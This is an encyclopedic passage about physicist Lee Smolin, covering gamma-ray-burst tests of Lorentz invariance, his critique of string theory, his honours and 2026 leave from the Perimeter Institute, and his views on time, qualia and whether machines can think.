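This is only a little over half of the full delay, because it leaves out the expansion of the universe. The photon had more energy earlier in its journey, and any gap between it and the other light stretched as space expanded. The standard formula, given in *The 300 TeV photon from GRB 221009A* (2025), raises the delay to about 1.1 seconds.

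The photon actually arrived less than 0.9 seconds after the first sign of the burst. Nobody knows exactly when it was emitted, but if it left after the burst began, its delay on the way cannot have been longer than that. The Fermi team concluded in 2009 that the energy taking the place of $E_P$ in the formula must be at least 1.2 times the Planck energy. A higher value means a weaker effect. A 2013 reanalysis of Fermi data by Vlasios Vasileiou and colleagues raised that minimum to 7.6 times the Planck energy.

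A more powerful test came on October 9, 2022, with GRB 221009A, the brightest gamma-ray burst on record. LHAASO, an observatory in the mountains of Sichuan, China, detected thousands of its photons, with energies up to several TeV (several thousand GeV). The burst was much closer, about 1.9 billion light-years by travel time, but the higher energies more than made up for that. By the same formula, an effect at exactly the Planck energy would have separated photons of 0.3 and 5 TeV by about 27 seconds. *The 300 TeV photon from GRB 221009A* interprets the LHAASO data as allowing a separation of less than 3.5 seconds.

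Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, put the limit at 10 times the Planck energy. Other analyses of the burst set weaker limits. *Multi-TeV Gamma Rays from GRB 221009A* (2025) quotes one of about 6 times the Planck energy. Xi and Shu (2025), in *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from GRB 221009A Using the DisCan Method*, shifted each photon's arrival time according to its energy and looked for the shift that made the burst sharpest. Their limits are $5.4\times10^{19}$ GeV (4.4 times the Planck energy) if energetic photons are slower and $2.7\times10^{19}$ GeV (2.2 times) if they are faster. *Probing Lorentz Invariance Violation at High Energies Using LHAASO Observations of GRB221009A* (2025) later checked the same method on simulated photons.

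So the data exclude theories in which the speed of light changes in direct proportion to $E/E_P$, at least at the strength one would naturally expect. These include some of the 2002 family, but not Magueijo and Smolin's original version, which predicts no delay. The data also don't exclude theories in which the change is proportional to the square of the energy. For a 31 GeV photon, that delay would be far too short to measure, and Xi and Shu's limit on the energy scale for it is a little under a millionth of the Planck energy.

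*The 300 TeV photon from GRB 221009A* suggests there may be a hint of such a non-linear effect. A Russian detector recorded the photon, about 60 times more energetic than LHAASO's 5 TeV ones, more than an hour after the burst. A single photon is very little evidence, and it may have come from somewhere else.

The result is awkward for loop quantum gravity. In 2002 Magueijo and Smolin wrote that several calculations in the theory predicted a shift in proportion to energy. Those calculations now look wrong, or at least irrelevant to the real world. This does not rule out the theory, because nobody had derived the shift from a complete version of it.

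### Two books about string theory

In *Three Roads to Quantum Gravity* (2001), Smolin was sympathetic to string theory. He described one road that led from quantum mechanics to strings and another that led from general relativity to loops. A few people had taken a third, setting aside both quantum mechanics and general relativity to look for new principles. He thought strings and loops probably described the same underlying theory, and he was trying to write a version of string theory that didn't assume a fixed background.

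*The Trouble with Physics* (2006) is a much angrier book. In 2003, between the two books, string theorists had found ways to describe universes with a positive cosmological constant, like ours, but the theory turned out to have something like $10^{500}$ possible versions. Some leading figures, including Susskind, responded by embracing the anthropic reasoning that Smolin had argued against since 1992. Also in 2003, Smolin wrote a technical review of the rival approaches and found that several results he had heard described as established were still conjectures.

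One of these was that string theory gives finite answers. Its calculations are a series of ever smaller corrections, and physicists commonly said that every term was finite, but Smolin could find a proof only for the first few. He also argued that string theory made no prediction that a feasible experiment could refute, that nobody had written down its basic equations, and that most of what people knew about it concerned strings moving through a background fixed in advance.

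In the rest of the book, Smolin asked why so many able people worked on string theory anyway. His answer was partly sociological. He described string theorists as unusually sure of themselves, uninterested in outsiders' work and inclined to believe a result because respected colleagues did, and he used the psychological term "groupthink". Young theorists knew that jobs went to people who worked on strings. He wanted universities to hire more independent thinkers alongside the technically brilliant, and to stop any one programme from dominating a field before experiments had supported it.

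Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist at Santa Barbara, replied in *American Scientist* in 2007. On background independence, he thought Smolin had confused the physics with the mathematical language physicists were using for it. His main example was Juan Maldacena's 1997 discovery of strong evidence that a universe with gravity can be exactly equivalent to a theory of particles, without gravity, on its outer boundary. The geometry inside that universe is not assumed at the start, and it can change. As for the sociology, Polchinski attributed string theory's popularity to the quality of its ideas.

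Smolin answered that Maldacena's conjecture had stronger and weaker forms, and that most of the evidence supported the weaker ones, in which certain quantities match on the two sides. Such matches don't show that the particle theory provides a complete quantum theory of gravity. The boundary is also still fixed, and the best-understood cases need a negative cosmological constant, whereas our universe's is positive. He added that he had meant string theory as a case study of how science goes wrong, and that his critics had mostly not addressed the general argument.

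Polchinski had the stronger argument about language. Rovelli and Smolin's own 1995 calculation used an imaginary flat geometry, which did no harm because the answer didn't depend on it. But Smolin was right that Maldacena's discovery doesn't yet describe a universe like ours, and nobody has since found an experiment that could settle whether string theory is true. Nobody has found one for loop quantum gravity either. Smolin's sociological charge is the hardest to judge. He helped found string theory's main competitor and had an obvious interest in the outcome, so his claims about hiring need checking, though that interest is no reason to dismiss them.

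*Einstein's Unfinished Revolution* (2019) returned to the older of his two problems. Smolin reviews the realist alternatives to the usual reading of quantum mechanics, including pilot-wave theory and the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens. None of them satisfies him, and near the end he sketches his own, in which the world is made of events, each with a limited "view" of the events that led to it. Things with similar views influence one another even when they are far apart. He intends this to explain the nonlocality that Bell found. He acknowledges that the work is unfinished and that he has not solved the problem he set himself at 17.

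### Honours

The Perimeter Institute's profile of Smolin and its *Research Faculty* page list his main honours:

| Year | Honour | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Majorana Prize, *Electronic Journal of Theoretical Physics* | Work in theoretical physics |
| 2007 | Fellow of the American Physical Society | Contributions to physics |
| 2009 | Klopsteg Memorial Award, American Association of Physics Teachers | Communicating physics to the public |
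| 2010 | Fellow of the Royal Society of Canada | Scholarly achievement |
| 2013 | Queen Elizabeth II Diamond Jubilee Medal | Contributions and achievements by Canadians |
| 2014 | Buchalter Cosmology Prize, first place | A paper on time and causality |
| 2016 | PROSE Award, Association of American Publishers | Publishing in cosmology and astronomy |

Smolin probably received the Jubilee Medal in 2013, the year the institute gives for him and his colleagues Myers and Mosca. Some accounts say 2012. According to Mitacs' *Diamond Jubilee Medals awarded*, the medal marked that year's celebrations of the Queen's 60 years on the throne, which probably explains the difference.

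The Buchalter Prize is the honour most closely tied to his later thinking. He shared the $10,000 prize with the cosmologist Marina Cortês for "The Universe as a Process of Unique Events", which models the world as events that cause one another in an irreversible order. Newswise's *Physicists awarded prize for groundbreaking work in cosmology* (2015) reports that the judges called the paper "a remarkable approach" to putting the flow of time into the foundations of physics.

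### The 2025 conference and the 2026 pause

In June 2025 the Perimeter Institute held a week-long conference, "Lee's Fest: Quantum Gravity and the Nature of Time", to mark its 25th anniversary and Smolin's 70th birthday. According to the institute's account, speakers disagreed about his view that time is fundamental but shared a respect for his work. Marcela Carena, the executive director, praised him for encouraging colleagues to take unconventional paths. Rovelli called Smolin his "closest, dearest, and best friend in physics".

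On January 30, 2026, the US Department of Justice released more than three million pages of files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty to sex offences in 2008, one of them involving a minor. The files included correspondence with Smolin. Epstein's role in funding Smolin's research went back to Smolin's time at Penn State. The Inquirer's *Jeffrey Epstein claimed he championed Penn's 'quantum gravity program'* reports that Epstein's name was on the university's paperwork for a 1990s grant from the Jesse Philips Foundation, and that Smolin confirmed Epstein was behind the grant. Smolin had told CTV News that the grant supported his group from 1997 to 2001 and that he received no funding after he moved to Canada, though he had earlier told *The Globe and Mail* that Epstein's funding began around 1999. The CTV report, CP24's *Physicist puts work with Waterloo, Ont., research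 centre on pause*, says he did not explain why several emails mention sponsorship by Epstein's own foundation.

Smolin's accounts of how long the contact lasted also differ from the record. CBC's *Canadian physics professor steps back from job over Epstein questions* (2026) reports that he told *The Verge* in 2019 that he had had no contact with Epstein since 2008, and told the *Waterloo Record* in February 2026 that the whole relationship came before his move to Canada in 2001. CBC found emails suggesting that the contact continued until at least 2013. In September 2009, two months after Epstein left jail, Smolin wrote that he would love to see him and catch up. Epstein offered to fly Smolin and his family to Florida for a weekend, and Smolin thanked him for the invitation. Other messages were about Smolin's research and plans to meet. Smolin did not answer CBC's questions about the discrepancies.

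CTV noted that nobody had accused Smolin of wrongdoing, and CBC said it had seen nothing to suggest that he did anything illegal or took part in Epstein's crimes. Carena told CBC on February 12 that, at the institute's request, Smolin had "agreed to pause his working relationship with us" during a review. The Inquirer later called this an ouster. The institute has not used that word, and its list of honours for 2025/26 describes him as a faculty member on leave. It does not appear to have announced the review's outcome.

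## From the nature of time to the question of thinking machines

Smolin first wrote about computation in relation to physics rather than brains. Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists, ran his piece *Information and Computation* in September 2001, the year he moved to the Perimeter Institute. In it, Smolin (2001) sorted physicists into three groups. Some assumed that everything that happens is a computation, and others had no idea what that meant. He belonged to a third group, who didn't know what it meant either but could see why it might be a useful way to talk.

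His reasons came from quantum gravity. Networks of changing relations, such as spin networks, look a lot like the systems that computer scientists study. Jacob Bekenstein had also conjectured that the most information anyone can observe through a surface is proportional to the surface's area. (Smolin gave the limit as four bits per Planck area, but the usual formula, $A/4\ell_P^2$, gives about 0.36.) Smolin liked the idea that area might simply be a measure of how much information can flow through a surface, as temperature is a measure of the average energy of molecules. But he wrote that nobody had yet built a physics on this idea, and that it might not work.

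### Two incompatible views of time

In 2001 Smolin still believed both that laws evolve in time and that time emerges from timeless laws. He said in 2013 that he was a little ashamed of how long he had taken to see the contradiction. One thing that forced him to face it was that theorists had tried for years to make time emerge from timeless equations, and he began to suspect that the idea was wrong rather than the technique. Another was that in 2003 string theorists took up the notion of a landscape of possible laws, which until then had been largely his private hobby.

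A few years later he began talking to the philosopher Roberto Mangabeira Unger, who had independently come to believe that laws evolve. Unger criticized him for writing about changing laws without thinking seriously about what this meant for time. If laws can change, time must already exist for them to change in, so the laws cannot produce time.

Smolin then wrote *Time Reborn* (2013) for general readers and, with Unger, *The Singular Universe and the Reality of Time* (2014), which made the case more rigorously. The central argument of these books is quite precise, though Prospect (2015) noted that his critics accuse him of arguing by metaphor, which is a fair criticism of parts of his work.

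### The Newtonian paradigm

The argument is about a method, which Smolin calls the Newtonian paradigm. A physicist lists the possible states of a system, finds a fixed law that takes one state to the next, and feeds in a starting state. For a ball thrown straight up, the state is its height $x$ and its upward speed $v$. If air resistance is negligible, the law gives

$$x(t) = x_0 + v_0t - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2, \qquad v(t) = v_0 - gt$$

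where $g$ is about 9.8 metres per second squared. A ball that leaves the ground at 20 metres per second is 15.1 metres up after one second and still rising at 10.2 metres per second. Feed in that later state, run the equations backwards, and the launch comes out. The equations fix the whole flight at once, as a curve, and nothing in them marks the point on the curve that is happening now.

Smolin has no quarrel with this method for a ball, or for any other small part of the universe. Smolin (2014), in *Time, laws, and the future of cosmology*, named three questions that it can never answer about the universe as a whole:

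- **Why these laws?** The method takes the laws as input, so it cannot explain them.
- **Why this beginning?** It explains each state by an earlier one, back to a big bang whose extreme uniformity it has to take as given.
- **Why does time have a direction?** Physicists usually assume that the basic laws work equally well backwards, yet people age and never grow young. The standard answer is that the universe began in a fantastically improbable state, which in Smolin's view replaces one mystery with another.

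He also pointed out that an experimenter can throw the ball many times, at different speeds, and so separate the effect of the law from that of the throw. The universe has run only once. Einstein's equations have infinitely many solutions, each describing a possible universe, and they don't explain why only ours exists.

These limits on the method are real, but they don't show that the laws change, since some facts may have no explanation. In *Time, Born Again*, a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll objected to calling any hypothesis necessary. He wrote that laws may or may not change, that time may or may not be fundamental, and that we will need data to decide. Carroll is right about the logic. Smolin also has to explain what makes the laws change. If a higher law does, someone can ask why that law holds and not another. Smolin admits the difficulty and suggests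 that the higher law might be weak and partly random, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Relativity is a second obstacle because observers who move past each other disagree about which distant events are happening now, so Einstein's theory seems to have no universal present. Smolin responds with shape dynamics, a reformulation of general relativity that makes size relative instead of time and keeps the theory's experimental successes. Shape dynamics shows that a universal present is possible, but doesn't prove that one exists.

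### From the present moment to the mind

Smolin's argument about the present moment also draws on consciousness. Many physicists believe in a "block universe", in which past, present and future all exist and "now" is no more special than "here". Smolin argued in *Temporal naturalism* (2013) that a description of a block universe can include only relations, such as one event being an hour before another. Picking out the present requires a further fact, such as the reading of a clock. But nobody needs a clock to know that a sensation of red is happening now. Smolin considered such sensations, which philosophers call qualia, undeniably real, so he concluded that the block universe leaves something out.

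A defender of the block universe can reply that every moment of a person's life contains a brain state with its own sensation and belief that *this* moment is now. That would explain why the present seems special even if it isn't. Smolin thinks this reply misses the point, because what a person knows about a sensation doesn't depend on its relation to anything else. A reader who doesn't share that intuition has little reason to accept his conclusion.

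Smolin's case against the Newtonian paradigm applies only to the universe as a whole. He says the method works for small parts of the universe, and a brain is one of them. A digital computer is an almost perfect example of the paradigm, because its memory has a fixed list of possible states and a fixed rule, $s_{n+1} = F(s_n)$, takes each state to the next. Smolin therefore needs separate reasons to doubt that a brain is a computer.

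Smolin told Horgan in 2015 that "outdated metaphysical baggage" was holding neuroscience back. His example was the assumption that anything which takes in information and reacts to it is "isomorphic to a digital programmable computer", or has the same structure as one. Taken literally, this is false, because a thermostat responds to information but nobody can program it to play chess. A neuroscientist can still hold the more modest view that a computer could simulate what a brain does, as it can simulate the weather, and Smolin's remark doesn't count against that view. He had studied neuroscience only briefly, at college, and he didn't name any discovery that the stronger idea had prevented.

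### "What do you think about machines that think?"

Smolin gave his reasons that same year, when Edge put this question to a large group of scientists and writers. Smolin (2015) began *Our Concept Of Nature* by separating two meanings of "think". The first is logical reasoning, which he agreed some machines can already do, though only by following "algorithms we program into them". The second is having a mind, with experiences, intentions, emotions and memories. He wrote that asking whether a machine could think in this second sense is really asking whether science can give a complete account of what a mind is.

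Smolin thought that people could in principle build a mind, because he is a naturalist, which means he believes that minds are part of nature and open to scientific explanation. But he doubted that a brain produces a mind *only* by running algorithms specified in advance, or by doing anything much like what the computers of the time did. He suspected that researchers had yet to discover key principles of the brain, and that they would have to understand what a living thing is, in physical terms, before they could understand a mind. People probably wouldn't be able to build an artificial mind until then.

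The rest of the essay outlines what might be missing. Physics describes things by their relations. For example, we know an electron's charge only by how the electron pushes and pulls on other things. Smolin supposed that some events also have internal properties, which no measurement from outside can reveal. One might know about them only by being the process in question. He proposed that qualia are internal properties of some brain processes. On this view, a scientist studying the brain of someone who sees red can find masses, charges and motions but not the experience of red.

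Smolin acknowledges that the idea is old. Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington held versions of it in the 1920s, and he wrote a paper called "No Matter, Never Mind, II" as a Hampshire student in 1974. The idea has the merit of taking experience seriously without adding a soul to physics. But it fits poorly with his objection to unobservable universes, because by his own account nobody can check from outside whether a process has internal properties either. Each person does have evidence of their own qualia, which is more than anyone has for another universe, but that evidence doesn't help an engineer find out whether a machine has qualia.

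### Does novelty rule out algorithms?

Smolin's other theme in the essay is novelty. People seem to have thoughts that nobody has had before. Smolin argued that nothing truly new can happen if nature consists of particles that move according to unchanging laws, so physics has to change to allow for novelty.

He offered two ways to do this. One is quantum entanglement, in which several particles share properties that none of them has alone. Laboratories can make entangled states that have probably never existed in nature. The other is Leibniz's principle that no two distinct things can have exactly the same properties. If two events had the same past, their futures would have to differ, or they would be one event. Smolin inferred that the basic laws cannot be both simple and deterministic. (A law that took account of an event's entire past could still be deterministic, because no two events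 would ever have the same past, but it wouldn't be simple.)

None of this shows that minds do anything an algorithm cannot. "New" can mean a new arrangement, and fixed rules often produce those. Smolin's own example is evolution, which makes new proteins. A chain of 100 amino acids, drawn from 20 common kinds, has $20^{100}$, or about $10^{130}$, possible sequences, so life on Earth can keep making new ones indefinitely under the same laws of chemistry.

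Entanglement doesn't help much either. To describe 300 entangled two-state particles, a computer generally needs $2^{300}$ numbers, about $2\times10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The calculation is hopeless in practice, but it follows an ordinary algorithm. If the brain needs quantum randomness, a computer can use a quantum source of random numbers.

Smolin needs a stronger kind of novelty, in which existing laws fail to cover a new situation, and he had already proposed one. According to his "principle of precedence", no timeless law determines the odds in a quantum experiment. Instead, the result copies one picked at random from the past results of systems prepared in the same way. If 700 of 1,000 identically prepared atoms came out "up", the next has a 70% chance of doing so, as quantum mechanics predicts.

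A system with no precedents might then do anything. When Smolin put this to physicists who build new quantum devices in Waterloo, they laughed, because a new experiment always gives random results the first time. He asked whether they could distinguish the usual trouble of getting equipment to work from the effect of nature forming a habit, and they said maybe. He thinks the idea is probably wrong but likes it because it can be tested. One problem is that after a single trial there is only one precedent to copy, so every later result would have to match the first. Smolin leaves cases with few precedents to a deeper theory.

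### Which events are conscious?

Smolin (2020) put these ideas together in *On the place of qualia in a relational universe*. He proposed five hypotheses about consciousness, although he had told Horgan five years earlier that physics wasn't ready to frame useful ones. He asked which physical processes come with experience, but didn't claim to explain why any of them should, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem.

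The paper builds on the theory of events and their "views" from *Einstein's Unfinished Revolution*. Smolin proposes that a conscious moment is one of these views. Most views are not conscious, because they have many near copies. A water molecule on the tip of his cat's whisker has countless counterparts elsewhere in the universe, and in his theory ordinary quantum mechanics describes such groups of similar views. Only views that are new or unique come with experience. He defines a distance $D(I,J)$ between the views of two events and counts the views as near copies if $D(I,J)$ is less than some small number $\varepsilon$.

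This is a limited form of panpsychism, the doctrine that all matter has some element of experience. Panpsychists face the combination problem, which William James illustrated in 1890 with twelve people who are each given one word of a sentence. None of them thinks the whole sentence. Similarly, if each process in a brain has its own internal properties, it is unclear how they combine into one person's experience of one scene. Smolin listed several such puzzles, and his hypotheses suggest answers to most of them.

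| Puzzle | Answer his hypotheses suggest |
|---|---|
| Why do qualia come bundled in a scene? | A view is a bundle from the start |
| Why does a scene take up a short stretch of time? | A linked set of events can have a joint view |
| Why is most brain activity unconscious? | Most events are routine |
| Why does a brain have only one scene at a time? | Only the smallest unprecedented views count |
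| Why do colours and tones form a scale? | They correspond to differences in energy |
| Why do sight, sound and smell feel so different? | None |

The answer about bundling is the best of these, because it starts with whole scenes and so doesn't have to build them from separate sensations. The answer about having one scene is much weaker. Smolin suggests that large biological molecules might be complex enough to be unprecedented. If the smallest unprecedented views are the conscious ones, a brain ought to contain many tiny minds, because it contains enormous numbers of these molecules. He concedes that he has not fully worked out how views combine.

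The idea also lacks a known biological basis. An unprecedented state might need many entangled particles, and Smolin admits that finding them in a warm brain "seems like pure fantasy". He mentions one candidate, the physicist Matthew Fisher's suggestion that the nuclei of phosphorus atoms could stay entangled in living tissue.

The theory does not favour brains over machines. Smolin says that clocks and other large devices are unique, as people and cats are. In the theory, consciousness depends on the physical state, not the program, so a computer might have conscious parts whatever software it was running, and two computers with the same software might differ. This agrees with his 2015 answer that a machine could have a mind, but that computation alone would not give it one.

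He has kept working on the idea. In *Physics, Time and Qualia* (2021), Cortes, Smolin and Verde suggested that qualia, time, quantum gravity and the puzzles of quantum theory might have a shared solution. Smolin proposed in *Consciousness in the causal theory of views* that a team of physicists, neuroscientists and philosophers test the theory. Other researchers try to combine it with the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of the brain as a hierarchy of models in *Condensed Past, Thick Present* (2026).

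### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Computationalists believe that anything carrying out the right computation has a mind, whatever its hardware. Their best argument comes from Chalmers, who agrees with Smolin that the hard problem is real. In "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995), he imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes.

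If the all-chip brain at the end has no experience, then experience either vanished suddenly, when the surgeons swapped one particular neuron, or faded gradually. A sudden loss from such a tiny change is hard to believe. In a gradual loss, the person would at some stage have only a faint experience of red while reasoning normally and sincerely insisting that it was as vivid as ever. Chalmers found that implausible too, and concluded that the chips would almost certainly preserve experience. This isn't a proof, because an opponent can accept that people might be that wrong about their own minds.

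Smolin's reply would depend on whether internal properties affect what neurons do. If they don't, the chips can copy the neurons perfectly and Chalmers's argument applies fully. Smolin would also have to explain why people talk about their qualia if qualia don't influence what they say.

His 2020 paper points to the other option, in which an unprecedented state has some freedom to affect what happens next, and evolution might have made use of that freedom. A chip without such states would not behave exactly like the neuron, so the surgeons could not replace even the first one. This answer is consistent, but it predicts that neurons sometimes behave in ways that contradict known physics, and nobody has found one that does. Even if somebody found such a neuron, engineers might learn to build parts that also have unprecedented states.

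### Laws that learn, and machines that learn

In *The Autodidactic Universe* (Alexander, Cunningham et al., 2021), Smolin and six co-authors, including the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, asked whether the universe might have learned its own laws. They compared theories of gravity and particle forces with a simple neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of connections between artificial neurons.

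Their network has two layers. A table of weights, $W$, turns a pattern $v$ in the visible layer into a pattern $h = Wv$ in the hidden one. The same weights, transposed, send it back as $v' = W^Th$. If the biases (fixed amounts added at each step) are zero, then

$$v' = W^TWv$$

and every pattern returns unchanged when $W^TW = I$, the table that leaves everything as it is. At that point the weights stop changing as well. With complex numbers in place of real ones, tables of this kind are the transformations by which quantum states change in time. A learning process can therefore settle into something that looks like a fixed law of physics. On the gravity side, Alexander and colleagues matched the geometry of spacetime to the visible layer and the connection, the field that loop quantum gravity also uses, to the hidden one.

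They stress that this is a correspondence, not an equivalence, and call their results "tiny, baby steps". That seems right, since the same equation can describe a pendulum and an electrical circuit without making them the same kind of thing. Their definition of learning is more useful here. They say a system learns when it changes its internal processes to make better use of the energy flowing around it, in pursuit of some goal. Evolution, scientists and computer programs can all learn in this sense, which doesn't require experience.

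Alexander and colleagues also took learning machines more seriously than Smolin had in his 2015 essay. They observed that systems which learn with little supervision seem more likely to produce novel output, such as chess tactics that are otherwise hard to discover, and might one day produce important theories in physics.

In mathematics, such machines have already made important discoveries. The Decoder reported in May 2026, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Nobody had programmed the method into the model. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts a vast number of weights, and the model's strategies result from this training. The computer still does fixed arithmetic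 with the weights, so it is running an algorithm, but not one that people "program into" it in the sense Smolin had in mind.

This is relevant to thinking in the sense of reasoning, where his description is now out of date. It also weakens his argument from novelty, since a computer has had what looks very much like a new idea. It is not evidence for or against the model experiencing anything, and experience was the sense of "think" he cared about.

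Smolin commented on AI in November 2023, at a University of Toronto symposium. The Varsity (2023) reported that he wanted machines that help people build "a future that we've never imagined before", rather than machines that try to predict what will happen. He said that babies don't predict whom they will meet, but meet someone and then ask who it is. He drew the contrast between predicting and discovering too sharply. Psychologists have found that babies look longer at events that violate their expectations, and language models, which learn largely by predicting the next word, can produce new mathematics. Edge also lists Smolin among those who responded to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, a 2014 talk that likened the idea of AI to a religion that enriches whoever runs the computers. Smolin does not appear to have published a detailed view of language models or of the risks of advanced AI.
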